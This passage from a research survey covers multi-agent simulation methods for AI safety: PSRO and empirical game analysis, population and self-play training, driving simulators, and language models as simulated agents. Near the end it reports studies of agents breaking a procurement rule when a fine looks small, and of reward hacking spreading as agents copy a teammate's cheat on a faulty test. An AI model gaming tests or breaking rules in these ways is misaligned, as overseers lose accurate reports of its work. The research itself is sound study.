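Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, propose a different compromise. (This is Yongzhao Wang, not the Wang of the spoofing or Go studies.) Their rule starts from an equal mixture and runs replicator dynamics on the payoff table, but stops once regret within the table falls to a chosen threshold. The result lies between the equal mixture and an equilibrium. In the invented game, if the rule stops with 20 percent Cautious left in the mixture, the best response is Fast, which earns 1.4 while Exploit earns 1. If it stops with 40 percent left, the best response is Exploit again, which earns 2 while Fast earns 1.8.

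In Leduc poker, a small six-card game, this regularized rule beat double oracle at every threshold that Wang and Wellman tried, and a moderate threshold worked best. It also converged faster than double oracle and fictitious play in four board games and in a model of an attack on a computer network. Their explanation is that an exact equilibrium of an incomplete table is often a poor guide to the full game. In Leduc poker, the regularized mixture had more regret than the equilibrium within the table but much less in the full game. The search did worse, though, when they always responded to the mixture with the lowest regret in the full game, possibly because that mixture changes little between rounds and so leads to similar responses.

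Another way to improve the target is to discard equilibria that rest on threats no agent would carry out. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) found that PSRO converged faster when it responded to subgame-perfect equilibria than when it responded to ordinary Nash equilibria. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026), the same team reported that a related refinement for hidden information produced better empirical games.

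### Measuring how well a search explores

Comparing these rules is harder than it looks, because each one builds a different set of strategies. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, argue that researchers should judge the whole set, whichever mixture the search happens to respond to. Their preferred measure is

$$\min_{\sigma \in \Delta(X)} \; \sum_i \varepsilon_i(\sigma),$$

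where $\Delta(X)$ contains every mixed profile over the strategies found so far, and the regret $\varepsilon_i$ counts deviations to any strategy in the full game. The profile that achieves this minimum is the *minimum-regret constrained profile*. Its regret can't rise as the set grows, and it reaches zero exactly when the set contains an equilibrium of the full game.

Finding this profile requires computing many best responses, so researchers usually settle for *solver-based regret*. They pick one profile from the table by some rule, such as Nash equilibrium, and measure its regret in the full game. Wang, Ma and Wellman add a condition they call consistency, which is that researchers comparing two searches should use the same rule to pick a profile from each.

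A zero-sum game from their paper shows what goes wrong otherwise. Strategy A loses 0.1 to B and 3 to C, and C loses 2 to B, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose B. Starting from A, double oracle and fictitious play both add C, which gives them identical sets. The equilibrium of that set (always playing C) has a regret of 2 per player, while fictitious play's equal mixture has a regret of 1.5. Someone who scored each method by its own mixture would conclude that fictitious play was ahead. But both methods could form the best mixture of A and C, which is about 59 percent C and has a regret of 1.22. In the next round, double oracle adds B and stops, while fictitious play responds with C again.

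Scoring can also hide a method's progress. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller card game, fictitious play still had substantial regret after 100 rounds when scored by its own equal mixture. It converged much faster when scored by the Nash equilibrium of its table, so it had found the important strategies. In Leduc poker, inconsistent scoring exaggerated the advantage of Lanctot and colleagues' rule over double oracle. With consistent scoring, the advantage was smaller and appeared only later in the search.

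Wang, Ma and Wellman also tested a common shortcut for games where exact best responses are too hard to compute. The shortcut pools the strategies from every search and measures regret against the pool. This gives only a lower bound on true regret, and the bound was looser for some methods than for others. In their test, fictitious play had the higher true regret but the lower regret against the pool. Low regret against the pool is therefore weak evidence that a predicted behavior is stable.

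### Different runs, different equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs, although a separate harm measure could still differ between equilibria. In other games the payoffs can differ too. In the original game, which has only Cautious and Fast, a search stops immediately from either starting point, but the accident rate it finds is zero if it starts from Cautious and 20 percent if it starts from Fast. Both results are exact equilibria, so the reported regret of zero is correct in each case.

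Wang and Wellman (2024), in *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, observe that the starting strategies and the tie-breaking rule almost fully determine which equilibrium double oracle finds. They tried to steer the search by changing what each new strategy maximizes. In a bargaining game, strategies trained on their own payoff led to equilibria with a combined payoff of 9.2 for the two players. When training also rewarded the product of both players' payoffs, the total was 13.9. To check that these higher-payoff profiles were equilibria, they trained new agents to deviate from them, and these agents gained only on the order of 0.01.

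The effect was larger in the network-attack game, which had a limit of 125 strategies. The defender's average payoff was −57 in the equilibria from the standard search. It was −13 when each new strategy was trained to give some weight to the other side's payoff, and −85 when each was trained to lower the other side's payoff as well as raise its own. Depending on this training setting, a security team could draw opposite conclusions about whether its defenses were adequate.

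Subject to the quality of the best responses, one run of PSRO in a game like this can support the claim that a harmful outcome is possible and stable, but not that it is likely or that no worse one exists. Repeating the search from many starting points gives a range of outcomes, and the worst equilibrium found is a lower bound on how harmful the worst equilibrium is. As with replicator dynamics, the share of runs that end in each equilibrium depends on the starting points, so it can't be used as the probability of that equilibrium.

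A modeler looking for bad equilibria could borrow Wang and Wellman's technique and reward new strategies partly for the harm they cause. The resulting profile would need a regret test with the agents' real payoffs, since it might be stable only for agents that value harm. Much of the research on steering looks for good equilibria instead. *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Gu and Wellman, 2025) trains each response to resemble behavior that has produced high total payoffs, and tends to find better equilibria than standard PSRO without extra simulation. This helps a designer who can recommend an equilibrium to the agents, but it could be too optimistic as a forecast of what unsupervised agents will do.

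### Strategies written as code

Since 2025, several teams have replaced the trained network with a program written by a language model. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the model the rules of the game and either the source code or a description of the opponents in the current equilibrium, then asked for a program that beats those opponents. They compared a single attempt, repeated revision after test games, and AlphaEvolve, a Google system that evolves many programs in parallel.

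The experiments ran the algorithm for 20 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that Google has since surpassed. One game was rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 throws, played against 43 programs from past competitions. The other was Leduc poker with 100 hands, played against one opponent that used a precomputed equilibrium, one that always called, and one that folded whenever it could. The table gives each method's average score and its loss to the opponent that did best against it. For the single-attempt and revision methods, the opponents were described in words.

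| How the strategies were made | Rock-paper-scissors, average | Rock-paper-scissors, worst loss | Poker, average | Poker, worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, single attempt | 130 | 67 | 40 | 20 |
| Code, repeated revision | 99 | 32 | 44 | 10 |
| Code, AlphaEvolve | 51 | 25 | 49 | 4 |
| Neural networks (PSRO) | −109 | 423 | 13 | 58 |
| Precomputed equilibrium | n/a | n/a | 40 | 0 |

More searching reduced the worst loss in both games. In rock-paper-scissors it also reduced the average score, probably because the search focused on strong opponents rather than on exploiting weak ones. Information about opponents was essential, because without it single-attempt programs had a worst loss of 614 points in rock-paper-scissors, even though they still averaged 135.

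The comparison with neural networks is less impressive than it looks, because the networks did far worse than random play, which breaks even on average in rock-paper-scissors. The worst losses are also only lower bounds, because nobody trained an attacker against the finished programs.

For safety work, the main attraction is that people can read the strategies. The best poker program estimates how often its opponent folds and uses that estimate to calculate the value of a raise. Against an opponent that always folds, it learns to bluff with any hand. A modeler could see from the code that this agent will be more aggressive toward timid partners, which would be hard to see in a network's parameters.

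Some of these systems accept a new program well before it is a best response. Hennes and colleagues' revision method stops as soon as the program breaks even against the current mixture. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) adds a program to its shared pool once it wins more than 60 percent of its games. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) searches for a fixed number of rounds and returns the best program found. These rules can steadily produce stronger strategies, but a pool that has stopped growing isn't necessarily close to an equilibrium.

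If agents can read one another's programs, writing strategies as code also lets them base their behavior on the other agents' code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models submit programs in games of this kind and observed strategies that maximized payoffs, cooperated or deceived. For example, a program can cooperate only with partners whose code shows that they will cooperate too. This can make cooperation stable in games where it otherwise wouldn't be, so a low accident rate among agents that see each other's code may not carry over to agents that don't.

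## Training a population of agents

PSRO adds strategies one at a time. A modeler can also train many agents at once, so that each learns while the others change. Researchers often call this *population-based training*, but they use the name for procedures that produce quite different background agents.

### Self-play, copying and leagues

The simplest training method is self-play, which was used to train the anchored driving programs. After each batch of games, the updated network plays the next batch against itself, so its opponents improve as fast as it does and are never much too strong or too weak for it.

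In the strict sense, population-based training is a way to choose training settings, such as how much a network changes after each batch. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, start many networks with random settings and run this loop:

```
for each network in the population, in parallel:
    train for a while with the network's own settings
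    measure its performance
    if it does badly compared with the others:
        replace it with a copy of a better network and its settings
        change the copied settings at random
```

*Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (2020) describes a version that replaces the worst 20 percent of networks with copies of the best 20 percent and multiplies settings by 0.8 or 1.2. The networks don't have to interact, and Jaderberg and colleagues also used the method for machine translation. Copying can reduce variety, because when a weaker network is replaced, any behavior unique to it is lost. A large population may therefore give a modeler many near-copies of one agent.

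A *league* gives agents different roles. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind used a league to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II. Every agent began as an imitation of human players. During the 44 days of training, DeepMind regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as extra opponents, and the league ended with almost 900 players.

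| Role | Number of agents | Opponents | After saving a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), past players it no longer beats and past main exploiters (15%) | Continues training |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their earlier versions if it rarely wins | Restarts as the imitation of human players |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | Sometimes restarts |

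When a main agent plays against past players, it meets the difficult ones more often. If it wins a share $w_B$ of its games against player $B$, it meets that player with probability

$$\Pr(B) = \frac{(1-w_B)^p}{\sum_C (1-w_C)^p},$$

where the sum covers all the candidates and $p$ controls how strongly the choice favors hard opponents. With $p = 2$ and three candidates that the agent beats 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time, it plays about 1, 23 and 76 percent of its games against them. DeepMind (2019) compares the exploiters to a friend who helps a player practice by exposing the player's flaws, without trying to beat everyone else.

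In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues measured what each part contributed. An agent trained only by self-play reached a rating of 1,519 but won an average of 46 percent of games against its toughest past version. Mixing in games against past players raised that win rate to 71 percent and the rating to 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Human recordings mattered even more, since an agent trained without them reached a rating of only 149. Much of the league's variety may therefore have come from human play.

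The final AlphaStar agents placed above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. They played under anonymous accounts, so the ranking doesn't measure how well they would do against an opponent who could study them over many games.

### Shared conventions and cross-play

The conventions that agents learn in self-play can be arbitrary. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two agents that meet face to face and can get past each other by both keeping to their own left or both keeping to their own right. Self-play rewards whichever convention the network finds and gives it no reason to learn the other. Training several agents together doesn't solve the problem, because they all play with one another and tend to adopt the same convention.

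*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) tested agents in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained without human data performed very well when paired with copies of themselves, but far worse when paired with a model of a human player.

*Cross-play* means pairing agents from separate training runs to see whether their behavior still works with agents they didn't train with. Suppose that Cautious agents in the invented game also have to pass each other. If two of them keep to the same side, they still earn 4 each and have no accidents. If they keep to different sides, they earn 1 each and have an accident 30 percent of the time. A modeler trains agents in four separate runs, and the agents in every run learn to be Cautious. The cross-play matrix gives the accident rate for each pairing.

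| | Run 1 (left) | Run 2 (right) | Run 3 (left) | Run 4 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (left)** | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| **Run 2 (right)** | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| **Run 3 (left)** | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| **Run 4 (right)** | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The diagonal entries show an accident rate of zero when agents are paired with others from the same run. The rate averages 20 percent over the six pairings of different runs. A regret test would not have revealed this problem, because two agents from the same run are in equilibrium. But cross-play only pairs agents that the modeler has trained. If all four runs had learned to keep left, every entry would be zero, even if the agents would later work with people who keep right.

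### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues proposed a remedy called *Fictitious Co-Play*. They first trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their *seed*, the random starting point of the network. They saved each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training. Agents with different seeds learned different conventions, and the saved versions of each agent differed in skill. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent to work well with them. Because the partners could no longer change, the new agent had to learn to adapt to them.

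In five *Overcooked* kitchens, the new agent outscored agents trained by self-play, in a group of 32, or with an imitation of human players. The next table shows what happened when Strouse and colleagues removed the less skilled partners from training. The scores are average deliveries per game with unfamiliar partners.

| Unfamiliar partner | All skill levels | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained partners with varied network designs |
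|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Varied network designs helped when all the training partners were experts, but added nothing when training already included less skilled partners. A modeler who fills a simulation with fully trained agents could miss failures that occur only with less skilled ones.

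The results held with human partners in an online study of 114 participants. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made more deliveries than teams with any other type of agent, and participants preferred it as a partner. In kitchens with two cooking pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favored one. Strouse and colleagues caution that covering the possible strategies in a more complex game might require an unrealistically large number of training partners.

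### Melting Pot's held-out agents

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a general test of how well trained agents handle unfamiliar agents in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Developers can train a group of agents as they like in any of 21 environments. Melting Pot then places members of the group with background agents that they did not encounter in training. It introduced the resident and visitor scenarios that Smith and colleagues later used for language models. Leibo and colleagues explain the need for both scenarios with the example of a self-driving car maker, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority or the majority on the road.

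Leibo and colleagues trained the background agents with special rewards to produce particular behaviors, and sometimes combined these behaviors with short hand-written rules. In one environment, for example, players harvest berries that grow poorly unless someone cleans a river, and one background agent cleans only when others do.

Training scores often predicted test scores poorly. In a version of the stag hunt, some agents trained to maximize the group's reward did about as well in training as agents trained to maximize their own. In the tests, these group-reward agents scored closer to random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so uncooperative background agents could exploit them.

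Another test fills every role with copies of a single agent. In an environment based on chemical reactions, one group did well in training and in the other tests but poorly in this one. Some of its members had learned specialized jobs and depended on others to do the rest.

The main score counts only the rewards of the agents under test, so it can leave out harm to the background agents. Leibo and colleagues also measured how much reward the background agents received. Agents trained for the group's reward generally scored lower than self-interested agents, but the background agents received more on average when playing with them. A developer who looked only at the main score could choose the agents that were worse for the background agents.

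### Diversity that changes the best response

Agents trained from different seeds may all behave similarly, so some training methods reward diversity. The kind of diversity they reward matters. Suppose the system under test learns its best response to each partner in the original game, Cautious and Fast.

| Partner plays Fast | System's best response | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Cautious | 0% |
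| 30% of the time | Cautious | 3% |
| 40% of the time | Fast | 14% |

The first two partners behave quite differently but require the same response from the system. The last two behave more alike, but the system has to respond differently to them, and the accident rate jumps. A method that rewarded only visible differences in behavior would favor the first pair, although the second is more informative about how the system adapts.

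*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents a method called CoMeDi that looks for agents that work well with themselves but badly with agents already in the population. If $J(\pi,\pi')$ is the score that agents $\pi$ and $\pi'$ earn together, the basic objective is

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi,\pi) - \alpha\, J(\pi,\pi'),$$

where $\pi'$ is an existing agent and $\alpha$ sets how much incompatibility counts.

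An agent can satisfy this objective without learning a useful new convention. It can recognize an unfamiliar partner from the partner's first few moves and then deliberately ruin the game. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) calls this self-sabotage. CoMeDi counters it with *mixed play*, which starts some games with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar partners, then rewards the agent for cooperating with a copy of itself for the rest of the game. An agent that sabotages games after an unfamiliar opening therefore loses reward.

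In an *Overcooked* study, people scored an average of 3.25 when paired with an expert human. Only the agent trained on CoMeDi's conventions did better, and the statistical evidence was borderline (p = 0.045). An agent trained to work with varied conventions can be a good partner, but the conventions may include some that no person or deployed system would use.

### Large-scale self-play in driving

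Self-play can also produce varied agents from a single network. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) trained one network on 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years, of driving in a simulator called Gigaflow. The training took less than 10 days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

The same network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. Each agent received information about its size and type, along with random weights for goals such as avoiding collisions, staying in its lane and obeying red lights. Some agents therefore drove cautiously, others often ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. No agent could see another's weights, so the network had to learn to cope with unpredictable neighbors.

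The network trained without any human driving data, yet it outperformed the best specialized programs on three established benchmarks. On one, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five. They attributed most of the others to the simulated traffic, such as IDM cars swerving into the network's car, or to scenes that began with vehicles already colliding.

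They also report that the network's cars averaged 17.5 years and more than 3 million kilometers of driving between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash for US drivers. But in that simulation, copies of the network controlled all the traffic, with weights that put safety first and with less random disturbance than in training. The result shows that careful copies of this network rarely have incidents when they drive among themselves, not that the network would crash less often than people on a real road.

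Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with networks about a tenth the size and much less training. On one benchmark, their networks scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's. Their failures show how self-play can produce the wrong conventions. In 63 test scenes, one network controlled both a car on a main road and a car on a side road as they approached the same junction or roundabout. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59 percent of the time. Hiding the stop line on the side road changed who yielded in only one scene. The convention was safe between copies of the network, but a human driver on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait.

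Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether self-play planners generalize to other traffic. In difficult scenes, their self-play planner scored 59 among other self-play cars, 47 in SMART traffic, 45 in IDM traffic and 37 in log replay. They conclude that such planners overfit to the agents they train with. But some of the drop may instead occur because self-play traffic is easier to drive in. The hand-written IDM planner, which had no training partners, also did best among self-play cars, scoring 21 there and 15 in IDM traffic.

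Results from Cornelisse and colleagues are more convincing because programs collided less often in the kind of traffic they had trained in, even when the training partners changed. Their self-play program without a human anchor collided in 1.0 percent of scenes with copies of itself and 2.7 percent with replayed human drivers. Programs trained directly against the replays had collision rates of 0.2 to 0.3 percent with replayed drivers, counting only collisions that the program caused, and 0.8 to 1.2 percent with copies of themselves.

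### Frequencies and shared blind spots

A trained population covers more behavior than a single opponent, so it gives a modeler more chances to find a failure. But how common each behavior is depends on the training procedure. Nine of the 12 agents training in AlphaStar's league were exploiters because Vinyals and colleagues wanted to find weaknesses, so that proportion doesn't indicate how many human players use such strategies.

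Suppose a population for the invented game contains equal numbers of Cautious, Fast and Exploit agents. A system that is always Cautious has an accident rate of 0 percent with Cautious agents, 10 percent with Fast agents and 30 percent with Exploit agents, for an average of 13.3 percent. If 90 percent of its real partners are Cautious, 9 percent are Fast and 1 percent are Exploit, the true rate is 1.2 percent. The modeler can correct the estimate by measuring the accident rate with each type separately and weighting the results by the real proportions, but those proportions have to come from outside the simulation.

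The Tartu experiment shows how much the choice of proportions can matter. Sisask and colleagues gave each driver a random collision penalty between 0 and 1. Drivers with a penalty below 0.1 were involved in 49 percent of collisions, although only about 19 percent of pairs included such a driver. If the researchers had left these drivers out and the others had driven as they did, the collision rate per pair would have been more than a third lower. Varying a parameter also doesn't always change behavior. Drivers with a low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty above 0.25 made no difference.

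Agents trained with different seeds can still all miss the same behaviors if they share a reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an *Overcooked* kitchen where onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup, so all the self-play partners learned to make onion soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with them then spoiled the soup of a human player who wanted to use tomatoes. More seeds would not have helped, because the reward gave no partner a reason to choose tomatoes.

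Sisask and colleagues found a more dangerous example, in which some cars learned to get past a red light by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane. The reward penalized cars for crossing the line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Changing the size of the penalty could not prevent this behavior, because the penalty did not apply to cars that went around the line.

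The simulator can also limit what a population learns. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians all move according to the same simplified steering model, called a "bicycle" model. Pedestrians therefore can't step sideways, so the cars never learn how to respond to that movement. *SHRED* instead trains each type of road user with its own movement rules, rewards and goals.

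Changing the network's design may not remove a blind spot either. The Go program that Tseng and colleagues built on a vision transformer also learned by self-play, and the ring trap still worked against it.

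## Language models as the simulated agents

Agents trained in a simulator learn only what the simulator rewards, but a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so a modeler can describe a situation in words and ask what the agent does next. Chen's elimination games and many recent safety studies use this method. Some use the models to represent people, and others use them to represent AI agents that run on those same models. The second use assumes much less about how closely the model's behavior matches that of whatever it represents.

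### What the modeler specifies

Choosing a language model settles only part of the agent's behavior. Its strategy is roughly

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \Pr_M\big(a \mid \text{prompt}(\text{persona}, \text{memory}, o)\big),$$

where $M$ is the model, $o$ is the latest observation, and the prompt is the text that the simulation assembles for the model to read. The persona describes who the agent is and what it wants. The modeler also decides what the agent remembers, which tools it can use, and which models play the other agents.

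Vera, Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation in Generative Agent Social Simulations*, simulated five agents at social events. The agents had names, personalities, occupations and social ties, and kept memories in plain language. Each agent started with an hourly plan that included dangerous activities, such as jumping from a roof into a pool. Every 50 steps, it reviewed the plan and could propose safer activities, which a separate "judge" model assessed. Agents running on Claude made 75 percent of unsafe plans safe, compared with 58 percent for Qwen-VL and 55 percent for GPT-4o mini.

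### GovSim and its successors

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early simulation of this kind. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. If every agent catches 10 tons a month, the lake refills each time and each agent has 120 tons after a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons.

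Most of the 15 models did almost exactly that, in the lake and in two mathematically equivalent settings. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, for example, never preserved the resource beyond the first month. The best model, GPT-4o, preserved it for the full year in 53 percent of runs, and in 33 percent when a newcomer told to be selfish joined the group.

Greed alone may not explain these collapses, since even a selfish agent that plans ahead has a reason to leave some fish. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of them to a failure to foresee the long-term effects of overfishing. Groups lasted much longer when the researchers told the agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. This was meant to make the agents consider the moral question "what if everybody did that?", but it also gave them the sustainable limit, so it may have helped mainly because they no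 longer had to calculate it.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, replicated the finding that large models could sustain the fishery with or without this prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. They also mixed DeepSeek-V3, a strong model at the time, with the weaker GPT-4o mini, and found that strong models could lead weaker ones to fish sustainably. A model may therefore behave differently in a group with other models than in a group of its own copies.

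Poor arithmetic can't explain every collapse. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models in a similar setting and also asked them questions about it, such as how fast the resource would regenerate. GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini answered several types of question almost perfectly, but their groups still exhausted the resource sooner than the best groups did.

Piatti and colleagues also had each model always choose its most probable next word. As in the SMART traffic simulations, this can hide rarer behavior.

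### Departures from rational play

Equilibrium analysis derives behavior from payoffs, but a language model receives the payoffs as part of a text, so researchers have to test how it responds to them.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which seven agents each received 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60 percent, and its members shared it equally. If all seven used the same pool, each token an agent contributed returned only $1.6/7 \approx 0.23$ tokens to that agent, so an agent maximizing only its own tokens would contribute nothing. Agents could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. The prompt did not give the agents a goal.

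Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, GPT-4o 13.7, and o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, only 5.4. People in a similar experiment had contributed 18.3, close to Llama's average, but they punished more often than they rewarded, while Llama almost never punished. Matching a human average is therefore weak evidence that a model would respond as people do when the rules change.

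In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by not cooperating but everyone would do better if all cooperated. In games played once, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other recent models almost always defected. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, but contributed nothing about 80 percent of the time in a three-player public goods game. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, none of the GPT-4o agents were free riders. The two games differ in length, group size, sanctions and the agents' instructions, so the comparison doesn't identify a cause. Still, a modeler can't assume that GPT-4o will cooperate in one simulation because it did in another.

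The newer models defect in a single game, as equilibrium analysis predicts, but simulating them is still informative when the rules support cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues tested several ways to support it: playing repeatedly with the same partner, seeing new partners' past behavior, delegating the choice to a mediator, and signing contracts with payments between players. They proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each, so equilibrium analysis alone gives little reason to prefer one, but the language models earned much higher payoffs under some than others. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

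| Arrangement | Equal mix of six models | After better-earning models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (two versions) | 0.23 and 0.32 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues treated each language model as a strategy in an empirical game and ran replicator dynamics, as if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. Contracts clearly outperform repeated play in the equal mix but have almost no advantage after the switch. A regulator choosing between them would need to know which models people use now and how quickly they switch.

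### Sensitivity to wording

Changing a prompt's wording can greatly change how language models play a game, even when the payoffs, and therefore the equilibria, stay the same. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The persona always described a strategic player that wants to maximize its payoff, but it was written as a plain paragraph, a descriptive bullet list or a table, as the team's earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), explains. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the paragraph and 23.0 percent with the bullet list.

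The next table gives the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of edit produced.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Wording of the game's instructions | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Format of the memory | 6 | 3 | 14 | 1 |

Chance could explain Gemini's result for the instructions and the memory results for every model except GPT-5.2. The persona results are much too large and consistent to be due to chance.

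If agents in the game with Cautious and Fast agents changed as much as GPT-5.2 did, from Cautious 98.2 percent of the time to 23.0 percent, the accident rate would rise from 0.4 to 15.4 percent. This increase would come entirely from a change in the layout of a paragraph.

Testing the prompt on one agent at a time would have missed part of its effect. Changing the prompt from a paragraph to a bullet list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four simple programmed opponents, compared with 75 when it played a copy of itself. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it for DeepSeek. In a simulated social network of 100 GPT-5.2 agents, the agents chose the same type of action 99.7 percent of the time after a similar change in format, but those that reposted or replied chose the same target only 55 percent of the time. Comparing only the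 types of action would have missed this change in who interacted with whom.

More capable models can have the same problem. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in an auction where a bidder does best by bidding its true value. Claude Sonnet 5 did so until the researchers restated the rules as a menu, after which its bids missed its true value by an average of about \$8.70. In many cases it had correctly derived the equilibrium bid for a different auction, in which winners pay what they bid. GPT-5 did not make this mistake.

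Information about payoffs can also make a model less likely to follow a rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to recommend a supplier of printer toner. A regulation required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged \$5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged \$2,800. Gemini 3 Flash followed the rule every time when the prompt mentioned no penalty, but only 34 percent of the time when the prompt said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was \$2,400. When the prompt described a likely audit and a \$7,200 fine, it again followed the rule every time.

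Adding a fine should never make a cost-minimizing agent less obedient if the agent assumes there is no fine when none is mentioned. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that the model became less obedient because it treated the small fine as a price for doing something that had been prohibited. The model may instead have assumed a serious penalty until the prompt described a mild one. Either way, a modeler who knew only the payoffs would have wrongly predicted that the fine would increase obedience.

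The same twelve models followed the rule between 43.5 and 89.5 percent of the time, depending on the wording and the fine. Some models also responded strongly to news about their peers. With a neutrally worded rule and weak enforcement, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time, but 92 percent when the prompt mentioned that a peer company had been fined.

### How cheating spreads between agents

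If agents respond to what others do, a modeler can vary the others' behavior and measure the response. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions. *Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fool the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

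Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In many of them, Vaid planted a cheat in a shared record of teammates' work and changed only one detail at a time, so any difference in cheating must come from that detail. The rates below come from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A sentence stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
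| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid considers two explanations. The record may act as permission, which fits the strong effect of the word "accepted". It may also supply a method, since every honest solution fails the test and the cheat shows how to pass. The rejected cheats support the second explanation, because many agents copied them even though nothing signaled approval.

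Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbors, unlabeled. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12 percent. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

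Warnings worked poorly when a cheat was marked as accepted in the record. In small teams, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20 percent when the cheat had no label.

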